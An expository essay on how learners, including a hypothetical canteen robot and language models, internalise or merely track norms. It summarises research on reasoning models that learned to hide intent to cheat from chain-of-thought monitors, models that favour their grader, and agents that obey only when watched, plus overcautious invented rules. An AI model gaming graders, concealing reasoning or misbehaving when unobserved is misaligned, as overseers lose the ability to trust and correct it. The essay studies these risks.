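### What a stored rule saves

An invented example shows when a rule is worth storing. The robot loses 30 points each time it is sanctioned by being switched off for the afternoon. If it tracks the staff, it uses computation worth 2 points each lunchtime, and it misjudges them and is sanctioned 2 per cent of the time. If it follows an internalised rule, it uses only 0.2 points' worth, but the rule is slightly wrong and the robot is sanctioned 6 per cent of the time.

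| | Computation | Chance of a sanction | Expected loss from sanctions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 2 | 2% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Internalised rule | 0.2 | 6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Tracking with cheaper computation | 1 | 2% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Internalised rule with more errors | 0.2 | 10% | 3.0 | 3.2 |

With the original figures, the robot does better to follow the rule than to track the punisher, even though following the rule gets it caught three times as often. Tracking becomes better if the computation it requires falls from 2 points to below 1.4, a reduction of just under a third. Tracking is also better if the robot has learned the rule so badly that following it leads to a sanction 10 per cent of the time.

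Harsher punishment can make the robot less likely to adopt the rule. For a sanction of S points, the rule is better when

$$0.2 + 0.06\,S < 2 + 0.02\,S,$$

which means when S is less than 45. If the staff raised the sanction to 60 points, the robot would lose 3.8 points with the rule and 3.2 by tracking. It would then be worth the extra computation to predict the staff more accurately. This assumes that the sanction doesn't also lead the robot to learn the rule better, which it might. But it does suggest that a community that wants newcomers to stop calculating should make its rules easy to learn before it makes its punishments severe.

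The table leaves out what a tracker gains when nobody is looking. Clearing the window table at half past one instead of two gains the robot 3 points. The rule's advantage is 0.6 points per lunchtime, so if the other figures stay the same, tracking is better once the robot is alone on more than one lunchtime in five.

A learner can also store a rule and still follow it only to avoid sanctions. The robot might follow the rule every day and do a full check of the staff, which uses 2 points, once every 30 lunchtimes. This adds less than 0.07 points a day and brings the total daily loss to about 2.07, still well below 2.6. The robot behaves as if it has internalised the norm until a check shows that the staff have stopped frowning or that the room is usually empty. Limited capacity therefore explains why a learner would stop calculating each time, but not why it would start to care about anything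 other than the punishment.

### A learner that rewards itself

Designers can build internalisation into an agent rather than wait for the agent to choose it. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner and a caregiver in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. The learner could turn on the spot or move forward, and it lost 0.045 points for each move forward. When it reached a green square, the caregiver gave it 0.4 points and a new layout appeared.

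An ordinary reinforcement learner got steadily better at reaching the green square while the caregiver was there. In another condition, the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and the learner's performance soon fell to zero. This drop came from continued learning rather than simple forgetting. Without the caregiver, every move forward only lost the learner points, so the best policy was to stop going anywhere. This is a simple form of the empty-room problem, with praise as the feedback instead of frowns.

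Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second neural network. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict how much social reward each action would bring in each situation. When the caregiver left, the learner received the predictions as rewards. Its total reward was

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i,$$

where R_e comes from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the network, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. The learner now went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

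The learner could also learn new things alone. In one test, the caregiver trained it with a single obstacle and left, and it then practised with five obstacles using only its internal rewards. It did better than a learner that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and its results did not differ statistically significantly from those of a learner that still had a caregiver. The internal network only has to recognise that an action deserves a reward, which is easier than working out the whole route, as the rest of the learner must.

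Rong and Kleiman-Weiner found the same pattern when the caregiver rewarded helping. A boulder blocked another player's way to the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that player arrived. A learner with the internal network kept moving boulders after the caregiver left, while a learner without it soon stopped.

### When internalisation is incomplete

The method failed when the internal network had too little training. Each doubling of the number of social rewards the network learned from cut its average squared error to about a tenth. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less and less often because it had found loops that the network wrongly rewarded. Continued learning moved it away from what the caregiver wanted, so a learner with a poor internal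 network may do better to stop learning when it is alone.

A caregiver can also cause mistakes by rewarding the learner at the wrong moment. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner warn that a learner praised for moving the boulder, which completes its part of the job, would treat moving boulders as the goal unless it could work out that the caregiver approved of this only as a means. Similarly, a canteen robot that the staff thank for stepping back from the window table could keep approaching the table in order to step back.

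Staying longer with the caregiver reduces these errors, but it takes up the caregiver's time and delays the learner's independence. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a learner is ready to leave when one more piece of feedback would improve its internal rewards too little to justify the extra time and delay. A learner can only weakly estimate this improvement from its own experience, and they suggest that cultural evolution could produce a better estimate over many generations.

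A canteen robot built this way would predict frowns. If clearing the window table early brings a frown 70 per cent of the time and each frown takes away 10 points, the network predicts a loss of 7 points. The robot gains only 3 points by clearing the table early, so it leaves the table alone even when the room is empty and no one can frown at it.

The network has to stop learning when the staff leave. If it kept learning in the empty room, and each unpunished clearing moved its prediction a fifth of the way to zero, four clearings would lower the predicted loss from 7 points to 2.9. From then on, the robot would clear the table whenever it was alone.

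The experiment also avoided a harder problem, because the caregiver was always present during training and rewarded every success. Waiters come and go, and they can frown only at what they see. A network that sees the whole room may learn that clearing the table leads to a frown only when a waiter is watching. That prediction is correct, but a robot that uses it as an internal reward has learned only to avoid getting caught. Designers could get a better result by giving the network a less detailed picture of the room, one that leaves out the waiters, so that it has to base its predictions on the table and the time.

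### Whether socialisation needs a drive for approval

Byrnes thinks that people avoid this outcome because they evolved an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward (*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, 2026). People feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and bad when that person disapproves. Imagined reactions have the same effect, so people can feel proud or ashamed when they are alone. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though they don't risk being caught by either.

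Byrnes expects that, without such a drive, rewards and punishments will teach an AI to break rules when nobody notices. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes an AI whose reward depends only on its outward behaviour and that behaviour's effects. It sometimes breaks a rule unnoticed and gets something it wants. Training then strengthens the habit, and the AI goes on to break more serious rules.

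Byrnes compares this with a person to whom an all-powerful being offers a series of bargains. On the first day, the person can save 100,000 people from HIV by causing slight discomfort to a distant alien. By the tenth, the person can get their spouse a small bubble tea by destroying a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but Byrnes expects people to refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

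Byrnes's explanation is a simplified hypothesis about the brain, and it resembles the network that learns only while the caregiver is there. In his account, the brain has inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people. While they are active, the brain updates its sense of what is good or bad in dealings with others. When nobody is there, the updating stops but the feelings remain, so a person who secretly cheats an absent friend doesn't gradually learn to feel fine about it.

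Byrnes also expects a learner to acquire the wrong lesson, "don't get caught being misleading," before "don't be misleading." Both require the learner to model what the other person believes, but only the first is closely tied to an immediate sign the learner can observe, the other person's annoyance. If he is right, designers can't get honesty by stopping the training early, because the learner will not have been honest at any stage.

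Byrnes is less sure whether a drive for approval would be enough. He reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI powerful enough to be certain it would never get caught might not have this restraint. But he also worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and hardly worries about annoying people with opinions he is confident in. This suggests to him that he cares about being honest, and not only about how others react. He concludes that motives of this kind can survive a large imbalance of power, but only with the right set-up.

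Byrnes distinguishes between taking pride in something because admired people value it and taking pride in it because one already enjoys it. A man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine. Byrnes would prefer an AI's pride to come from enjoyment. For instance, he suggests that an AI that dislikes confusion might come to take pride in being clear and honest. An AI that starts from other people's approval is more likely to learn to make a good impression.

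That preference causes trouble for silly rules. An uncleared table isn't enjoyable in itself, so the robot would have to take pride in the window-table rule because the staff care about it, and Byrnes trusts that route less. Designers might instead give the robot a general liking for following local customs. According to Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, people seem to have something similar, psychological mechanisms for learning the rules around them, complying with them and punishing those who don't. These mechanisms appear to work largely automatically, which would explain why people can follow many norms with little effort.

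### Culture, incentives and upbringing

Readers of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought Byrnes gave too much weight to inborn drives. One argued that much of morality comes from culture, because for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer, yet few objected. Concern for distant strangers spread later, partly through reasoning and argument, and some people now feel it deeply. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because their drives make them want to, and that the movements that spread appeal to feelings people already have, such as compassion or spite.

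Another reader put more weight on incentives, arguing that antisocial behaviour rarely benefits people for long because they depend on one another and communities catch most serious offenders. This reader guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep accepting the secret bargains. Byrnes mostly agreed. He uses human kindness as proof that such motives are possible, and doesn't claim that everyone has them. Incentives explain much of daily life, but they don't easily explain why people cooperate in anonymous one-off games.

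A third reader suggested raising AI systems as people raise children, with teaching and conversation before they become too powerful. Byrnes answered that identical twins raised in different families in the same country have personalities about as similar as those of twins raised together. He thinks no upbringing can make up for a badly designed reward. But he accepts that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals.

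The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the twin evidence is about personality, while socialisation is about learning a particular community's norms. Inborn drives may explain why people care about norms at all, but children learn the customs of the place where they grow up, whatever their genes. A canteen robot can learn the local norms from the staff, but its designers have to build in the drive to follow them.

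Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that internalising social rewards suits any agent that can't plan far enough ahead to work out what it needs to survive in a complex world. It can value the goals that earlier generations settled on without having to discover for itself why they are useful. This is close to Demski's argument, except that the agent doesn't have to decide to change its goals, because evolution or a designer has already arranged for it to acquire them. That removes the objections about changing back later and about rules that only look like goals, though people can still teach the agent the wrong thing.

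### What penalties teach language models

An experiment at OpenAI bears on whether penalties lead AI systems to adopt a rule or to track whoever enforces it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives their developers some view of what the models are trying to do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning but still often cheated.

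The penalty partly taught the model to leave out of its reasoning what it was doing, so anyone who judged the model by that reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

This result is a problem for Demski's fourth premise. People can socialise an agent that is unable to hide its attitudes, but if they punish the attitudes they can see, they may train it to hide them. The model didn't need to plan any deception, because training made penalised text less likely, and leaving out a sentence is a smaller change than giving up a useful shortcut. In the canteen, the staff could produce the same effect by switching the robot off whenever its screen showed a preference for clearing the window table.

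The other finding concerns the *grader*, the person or program that scores a model's work during training. It is hard to tell whether a model is serving its users or its grader, because work that helps users usually also scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that switches to one way of writing a loop after researchers convince it that its grader prefers that way. The model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user would like the same style.

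Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models further on invented documents so that the models believed the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They then tested whose wishes the models followed, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often than earlier ones.

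This fits two explanations. Reinforcement learning may reward attention to whoever gives the rewards, and tracking may become more worthwhile as an agent becomes more capable. The comparison can't separate them, because the later versions had more training and, presumably, more ability. It also doesn't show what would have happened with the safety training that developers normally add to discourage such behaviour.

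The canteen's designers could run the same kind of test by leading the robot to believe that the manager who scores its work wants every table cleared immediately, while the staff still want the window table left until two. Before two, the robot would leave the plates on the window table if it had adopted the staff's norm, and clear them if it was tracking the manager.

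## What inference errors do to behaviour and to the norms passed on

A robot can sincerely adopt the staff's norms and still get some of them wrong. Newcomers who learn by watching the robot may then copy its mistakes, which can persist after the robot is gone.

### Four kinds of error

A learner can miss a norm, infer one that doesn't exist, misjudge the boundary of a real one, or hold the right rule for the wrong reason. Frowns in the canteen correct only some of these errors.

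| Error | What the robot believes | What it does | Do frowns correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed norm | It may clear any table at any time | Clears the window table at noon | Yes |
| Invented norm | Nobody may clear tables by candlelight | Stops work when the lights fail | No |
| Boundary too narrow | The window table is off limits until half past one | Clears it at 1:40 | Yes |
| Boundary too wide | The window table is off limits all day | Leaves the plates there all afternoon | No |
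| Wrong reason | The midday sun makes the plates there too hot to carry | Waits until two, except on cloudy days | Partly |

When a robot learns norms from people's frowns, the frowns correct errors that lead it to break a norm in front of somebody. They don't correct excessive caution, because a robot that leaves a table alone unnecessarily breaks no rule. The staff may grumble that it is slow, but that gives it no reason to doubt any particular rule. Over time, sanctions therefore teach a learner the norms it has missed but don't remove the ones it has made up, whether prohibitions or obligations. A robot that thinks it must straighten every chair it passes will keep doing so, and will never find out that nobody minds if it stops.

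Inferring the wrong reason for a norm does no harm until circumstances change. When the robot clears the window table on a cloudy day and sees a frown, it learns that its rule was wrong, but it may just conclude that plates stay hot on cloudy days too, instead of questioning its reason. A robot that obeys only because someone is watching makes a similar mistake, and may have a motive to hide it.

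Believing the wrong reason for a rule can even be an advantage. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies generations of agents that learn from their predecessors' data, where models that lead to better actions become more common. A wrong model can persist despite an alternative that fits the data better, if that alternative leads to worse actions. For example, a robot that believes the rule exists because plates are hot may follow it more reliably than one that has noticed the rule has no purpose.

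### Why an invented rule survives

A *learning trap* is a false belief that discourages the exploration needed to correct it. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) found that people form such beliefs even with extensive experience. Its participants decided whether to approach cartoon insects. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) used a version with bees that differ in four features. Approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one loses 5. The dangerous bees are those with both of two particular features, such as spots and antennae. Someone who avoids every spotted bee never loses points but misses a third of the friendly bees.

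In the original study, about 45 per cent of participants settled on a one-feature rule and about 20 per cent found the correct two-feature rule. The window-table rule also has two conditions, the table and the time, so a robot that ignores the time falls into the same trap as the participants who settled on one feature.

Budiono and colleagues then let participants watch a partner's choices, but not the results. In their second experiment the partner was a program. A third of the 25 trapped participants whose partner followed the right rule found it, while none of the 19 who carried on alone did. More than 90 per cent of the 24 whose partner used the other one-feature rule stayed trapped, although that partner also approached bees they were wrongly avoiding. The researchers suggest that it is hard to work out someone else's rule from their choices, and that participants may have dismissed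 a partner who was visibly making mistakes. Similarly, the canteen robot can see waiters clear the window table at three, but it still has to work out that they are following a rule that depends on the time, rather than breaking the rule it believes applies.

Patient learners have more reason to test their beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask which false beliefs about punishment can survive among people who learn rationally and care about their future. Suppose children grow up believing that lightning strikes criminals. A patient young person would commit a few crimes to test this, because the answer would be useful for life, and the belief would soon die out.

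The Code of Hammurabi relied on a more durable superstition. An accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death. This deters false accusations only if people believe that the river spares the innocent. In the model of *Superstition and Rational Learning*, young criminals commit crimes, face accusations and learn that crime leaves them worse off. Someone would have to make a false accusation to discover the truth about the river, but accusers get a chance to act only after a crime. Because crimes are rare, the knowledge would seldom be useful, so even patient accusers don't experiment.

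Beliefs about sanctions differ in how many departures from normal behaviour it takes to test them. The robot can find out what happens if it clears the window table at three by doing it. It can find out what happens to a waiter who ignores somebody else's breach only if someone breaks the rule and a waiter then ignores it, so a false belief about that could last much longer.

### When to follow a rule that may not exist

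While the robot is still unsure, it has to decide whether to act as if the rule exists. Let *p* be the probability of the rule, *c* the loss from complying and *v* the loss from violating a rule that does exist. Complying loses *c* for certain, and going ahead loses *pv* on average, so the robot should comply when

$$p > \frac{c}{v}.$$

At ten to two, waiting another ten minutes loses the robot 1 point, because it loses a tenth of a point for each minute the plates stay dirty. If its designers have set the loss from breaking a norm at 20 points, whether or not anyone is watching, the robot should wait whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 0.05.

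Oldenburg and Tan used two simpler methods. In the experiment with 68 candidate rules, the learner followed a rule once its probability reached 0.95. In other experiments, agents *sampled* norms, following each one for a while with a probability equal to their belief in it. The table shows the average points each method loses in the canteen example.

| Probability of the rule | Comply above 0.05 | Comply from 0.95 | Sample |
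|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 18 | 2.7 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the robot clears the table even when it is 90 per cent sure that it shouldn't. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that thresholds may suit cases where violations are serious, but the formula implies that more serious violations call for a lower threshold than theirs. In their simulated world, an apple is worth 1 point, and an agent loses 1 point for breaking a prohibition and 0.01 for each action. No fixed threshold suits every case, because an agent that would have to give up an apple for good should be almost certain of the rule before complying, while one that could avoid a breach with a single extra step should comply even if it is only 1 per cent sure.

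These methods save computation because the agent doesn't have to average over every possible set of norms. But a low threshold causes trouble when the list of candidate rules is long. Each of the 68 rules started with a probability of 5 per cent, and four of them forbade moving while facing north, east, south or west respectively, so an agent that obeyed all four could never move. The formula still works if *c* includes everything the agent fails to do, but the agent then has to calculate *c* for combinations of rules as well as for each rule alone.

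The formula also ignores what the robot could learn by breaking the rule. Suppose one attempt would show whether the rule exists, and the same ten-minute wait comes up every lunchtime. If the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rule exists, testing it loses fewer points than always waiting, provided the robot will work there for at least three lunchtimes. That minimum rises to 20 lunchtimes at 50 per cent and 172 at 90 per cent. A robot that samples will run some of these tests by accident. But the staff have to put up with every breach, so a robot that can ask should do that first.

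### What survives a change of staff

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms persist after the agents who practise them die. Six learning agents shared the world of apples and a river, two in each of three roles. At the start, three experienced agents practised five norms. When an agent died, a newcomer took over its role with only a 5 per cent belief in each candidate rule. Agents died at different times, so newcomers always had older agents to watch.

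The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It applied to everyone, so a newcomer had five others to learn from. Obligations depended on an agent's role, so a new cleaner could learn its duties only from the other cleaner. The groups forgot all the obligations they had started with, even when agents lived for 600 steps. This surprised Oldenburg and Tan, since a single learner had needed only 300 steps to learn most of the norms from experienced agents.

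They suspect that sampling caused some of the forgetting. Every ten steps, agents redrew the norms they would follow, and an agent that failed to redraw an obligation partway through a job abandoned it. If a job spans two draws and an agent is 70 per cent sure of the obligation, it finishes the job only 49 per cent of the time. Newcomers then see less evidence of the obligation, believe in it less and carry it out even more rarely. Prohibitions are less vulnerable, because an agent that drops one for ten steps breaks it only if an opportunity comes up in that time. Agents used sampling in every version of the experiment, so the results don't show how much of the forgetting came from sampling and how much from having a single role model.

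In a canteen, the norms most at risk of dying out are duties that belong to one job, such as a night porter leaving a lamp on for the baker. The window-table rule applies to everyone and comes up every lunchtime, which should help it last.

Agents can also pass on norms that began as mistakes. In Oldenburg and Tan's experiment with three agents that started with no norms, one of the most common rules to emerge usefully required agents in one role to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent dirty. It appeared in about eight of 13 runs. A rule against moving when the river was more than 60 per cent dirty appeared just as often, and a rule against moving while facing east appeared in about six.

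Suppose one of these agents wrongly guesses that nobody may move while facing east, and so stands still whenever it faces east. The others treat this as evidence for the rule and become more likely to try it themselves, which then seems to confirm the original guess. Once everyone shares the guess, it becomes true. If the agents also began to sanction anyone who walked east, they would have a silly rule in the full sense.

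### A chain of learners

In *iterated learning*, people learn from others who learned the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out the long-run result of this process in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Their examples are languages, but the mathematics applies to anything learners infer from behaviour.

Suppose the canteen replaces its robot every year, and each new robot watches the old one once, after two o'clock. It considers two norms. Under norm A the window table is off limits until two, and under norm B it is off limits all day. A robot that holds A clears the table after two 90 per cent of the time, and a robot that holds B leaves it alone 90 per cent of the time. New robots give A a prior of 0.2, perhaps because their designers made rules with times in them hard to represent. If a new robot sees the old one clear the table, its belief in A is

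$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx 0.692.$$

If the old robot leaves the table alone, the same calculation gives 0.027. Suppose the new robot then adopts each norm with a probability equal to its belief in it. If the old robot held A, the chance that the new one does too is

$$0.9\times0.692+0.1\times0.027\approx 0.63.$$

If the old robot held B, the chance that the new one recovers A is 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 0.09. Starting from a robot that holds A, the probability of A falls to 63 per cent after one replacement, 43 per cent after two and 23 per cent after five. It settles where losses and recoveries balance:

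$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.37}\approx 0.2.$$

This is the prior that each robot started with. Griffiths and Kalish prove the same result for any number of hypotheses and almost any evidence, provided that all learners share a prior, know how behaviour depends on the norm and choose hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. The influence of the original robot's behaviour fades with each replacement, while the prior affects every robot in the chain. More evidence only slows the drift. If each robot watches three times instead of once, A survives a replacement 89 per cent of the time, but its probability still falls to 39 per cent after ten replacements and 21 per cent after thirty.

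For Griffiths and Kalish, a prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to learn, such as limits on working memory, and they stress that it need not be an innate belief. If a community's newcomers all have the same limits, its norms will drift towards those that such learners find easy, even if each newcomer learns as well as its evidence allows. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment in which people passed mathematical functions from one learner to the next, and the functions moved towards the participants' own biases, as the theory predicts.

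The outcome changes if each learner simply picks the likelier norm. A robot that sees the old one clear the table always adopts A, because the probability of A is then 0.692, and otherwise it adopts B. Norm A survives a replacement 90 per cent of the time and, once lost, returns at 10 per cent of replacements, so its long-run share is one half. The prior makes no difference as long as it is above the error rate of 10 per cent. If the prior for A were only 0.05, seeing the table cleared would raise it to 0.32, still less than half. Every new robot would then adopt B whatever it saw, and A would disappear after one replacement. These learners copy more faithfully than those that sample, but a small rise in the error rate can eliminate a norm.

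AI systems already form chains like this when developers train a language model on an earlier model's output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats this as iterated learning, with the model's biases in place of the prior. Earlier work had proved, under certain assumptions, that such training steadily amplifies those biases. The paper's experiments also showed less regular changes, including the loss of particular linguistic constructions. A fleet of canteen robots that learned from one another's logs could lose the "until two" in the same way.

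This chain has no other staff, whose frowns would help preserve a norm that newcomers tended to miss. Frowns would do little for A, because its rival makes the robots too cautious, and nobody frowns at a robot for leaving a table alone.

### Norms that hardly anyone supports

Learners can also identify a norm correctly but misjudge the people who enforce it. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others accept it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) cites a study in which students were less comfortable with drinking than they thought other students were, and another in which white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other whites' support for segregation.

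It is harder to explain why people enforce a norm they dislike than why they comply with it. Centola and colleagues suggest that people who comply insincerely worry about looking insincere, and that criticising others is an easy way to seem sincere. A waiter who thinks the window-table rule is absurd may frown at the robot so that nobody suspects him.

The simulation had 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five were true believers, who always complied and, if they saw too many violations, enforced the norm by pressing others to comply. The other 995 opposed the norm with a strength *S* between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on an agent was the share of its neighbours enforcing the norm minus the share enforcing the opposite. An opponent complied if the pressure exceeded *S*, and also enforced the norm if it exceeded *S* + 0.125. The extra 0.125 represents the effort of enforcing.

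When the five believers lived next to each other, the norm took over almost the entire population. An opponent with three believers among its eight neighbours feels a pressure of 0.375, which makes it enforce the norm if *S* is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of opponents. Each opponent that gives in adds to the pressure on its own neighbours, and the norm spreads outwards. The believers can soon stop enforcing the norm because their opponents are enforcing it.

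The norm did not spread when the five believers lived far apart, or when every agent could see all the others, because five enforcers among 1,000 agents create a pressure of only 0.005. It also spread less when more than about 1% of local ties were replaced with random ones, and did not spread when more than 10% were. Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem. Agents that see only their neighbours can mistake a local cluster for general opinion, while random ties give them a more representative picture.

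Real neighbours may know more about each other than these agents do. The paper cites research on five vegetarian housing cooperatives, where close local ties helped people perceive the norms more accurately because friends admitted to each other that they broke the rules. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no empirical studies that clearly favour their mechanism over simpler ones, such as people complying because they wrongly expect others to enforce the norm. A norm that rests on that false expectation would be fragile, since a single unpunished breach could expose the mistake.

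In a variation, agents that enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, and the norm then collapsed. The converts no longer had to prove their sincerity, and most did not care enough to enforce the norm for its own sake. As they stopped enforcing it, pressure on the remaining opponents dropped, and two-thirds of the population stopped complying. The result depends on the assumption that people with weak convictions rarely criticise others. If that is right, a newcomer who internalises a norm but never criticises anyone does less to sustain it than an insincere one who criticises others often.

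A robot that sees all the staff frown would be right that the norm exists but wrong to infer that they want it. The mistake matters most if the robot's designers have trained it to punish whatever the group punishes. In the simulation, two enforcing neighbours out of eight lead about a third of the norm's opponents to enforce it too, and three lead about two-thirds to do so. A robot that joined in as the third enforcer could double the number of people who enforce a rule they dislike.

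### Telling the learner

Many of these errors persist because the learner has to infer what somebody could have told it. A robot that reads the notice "Window table: not before two" learns about a norm it might have missed and when that norm ends. Each new robot can also learn from the notice instead of from the previous robot, which shortens the chain of learners. Even if someone told only half of the robots with the all-day rule that it ends at two, the long-run share of norm A would rise from 20 to about 75 per cent.

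A waiter needs only a few more words to explain a sanction. A frown at half past one left the robot with five possible rulebooks, which differed only in when the restriction ended. If the waiter adds "not before two", only one is left. If he also admits that nobody knows why, the robot can drop its theory about hot plates.

Written rules never cover everything. If the staff push two tables together by the window, the notice doesn't make clear whether both are off limits, so the robot needs someone to ask. The robot can also ask about a possible rule instead of breaking it to see what happens. Suppose a question takes up 2 points' worth of a manager's time and the robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rule exists. Asking loses fewer points than always complying if the robot will work there for at least five lunchtimes, whereas breaking the rule to test it does so only if the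 robot will work there for at least 20. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that if newcomers can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, that limits how normatively competent any of them can be.

The essay proposes *Model Specification Institutions* to give AI agents such rulings. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down a community's norms, supply examples of compliant behaviour and answer agents' new questions. A retailers' association might use one to decide whether a purchasing agent may drop a supplier at a local politician's request. Since a jury can't consider every question, some answers would be predictions of what a jury would say. The essay calls for real cases to keep correcting these predictions. Without them, each version of the predictor might learn from the previous version's answers, and its rulings could drift as the robots'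 rule did.

None of this reveals that a norm is unpopular if the staff give the manager the same insincere answers they give each other. Centola and colleagues describe an experiment by Solomon Asch in which people publicly agreed with a group judgement they knew to be false, but stopped when the researchers guaranteed their anonymity. The manager could therefore hold a secret ballot on the window-table rule. The robot should still leave the table alone until the staff hear the result and agree to drop the rule, because a norm that nobody wants can remain in force.
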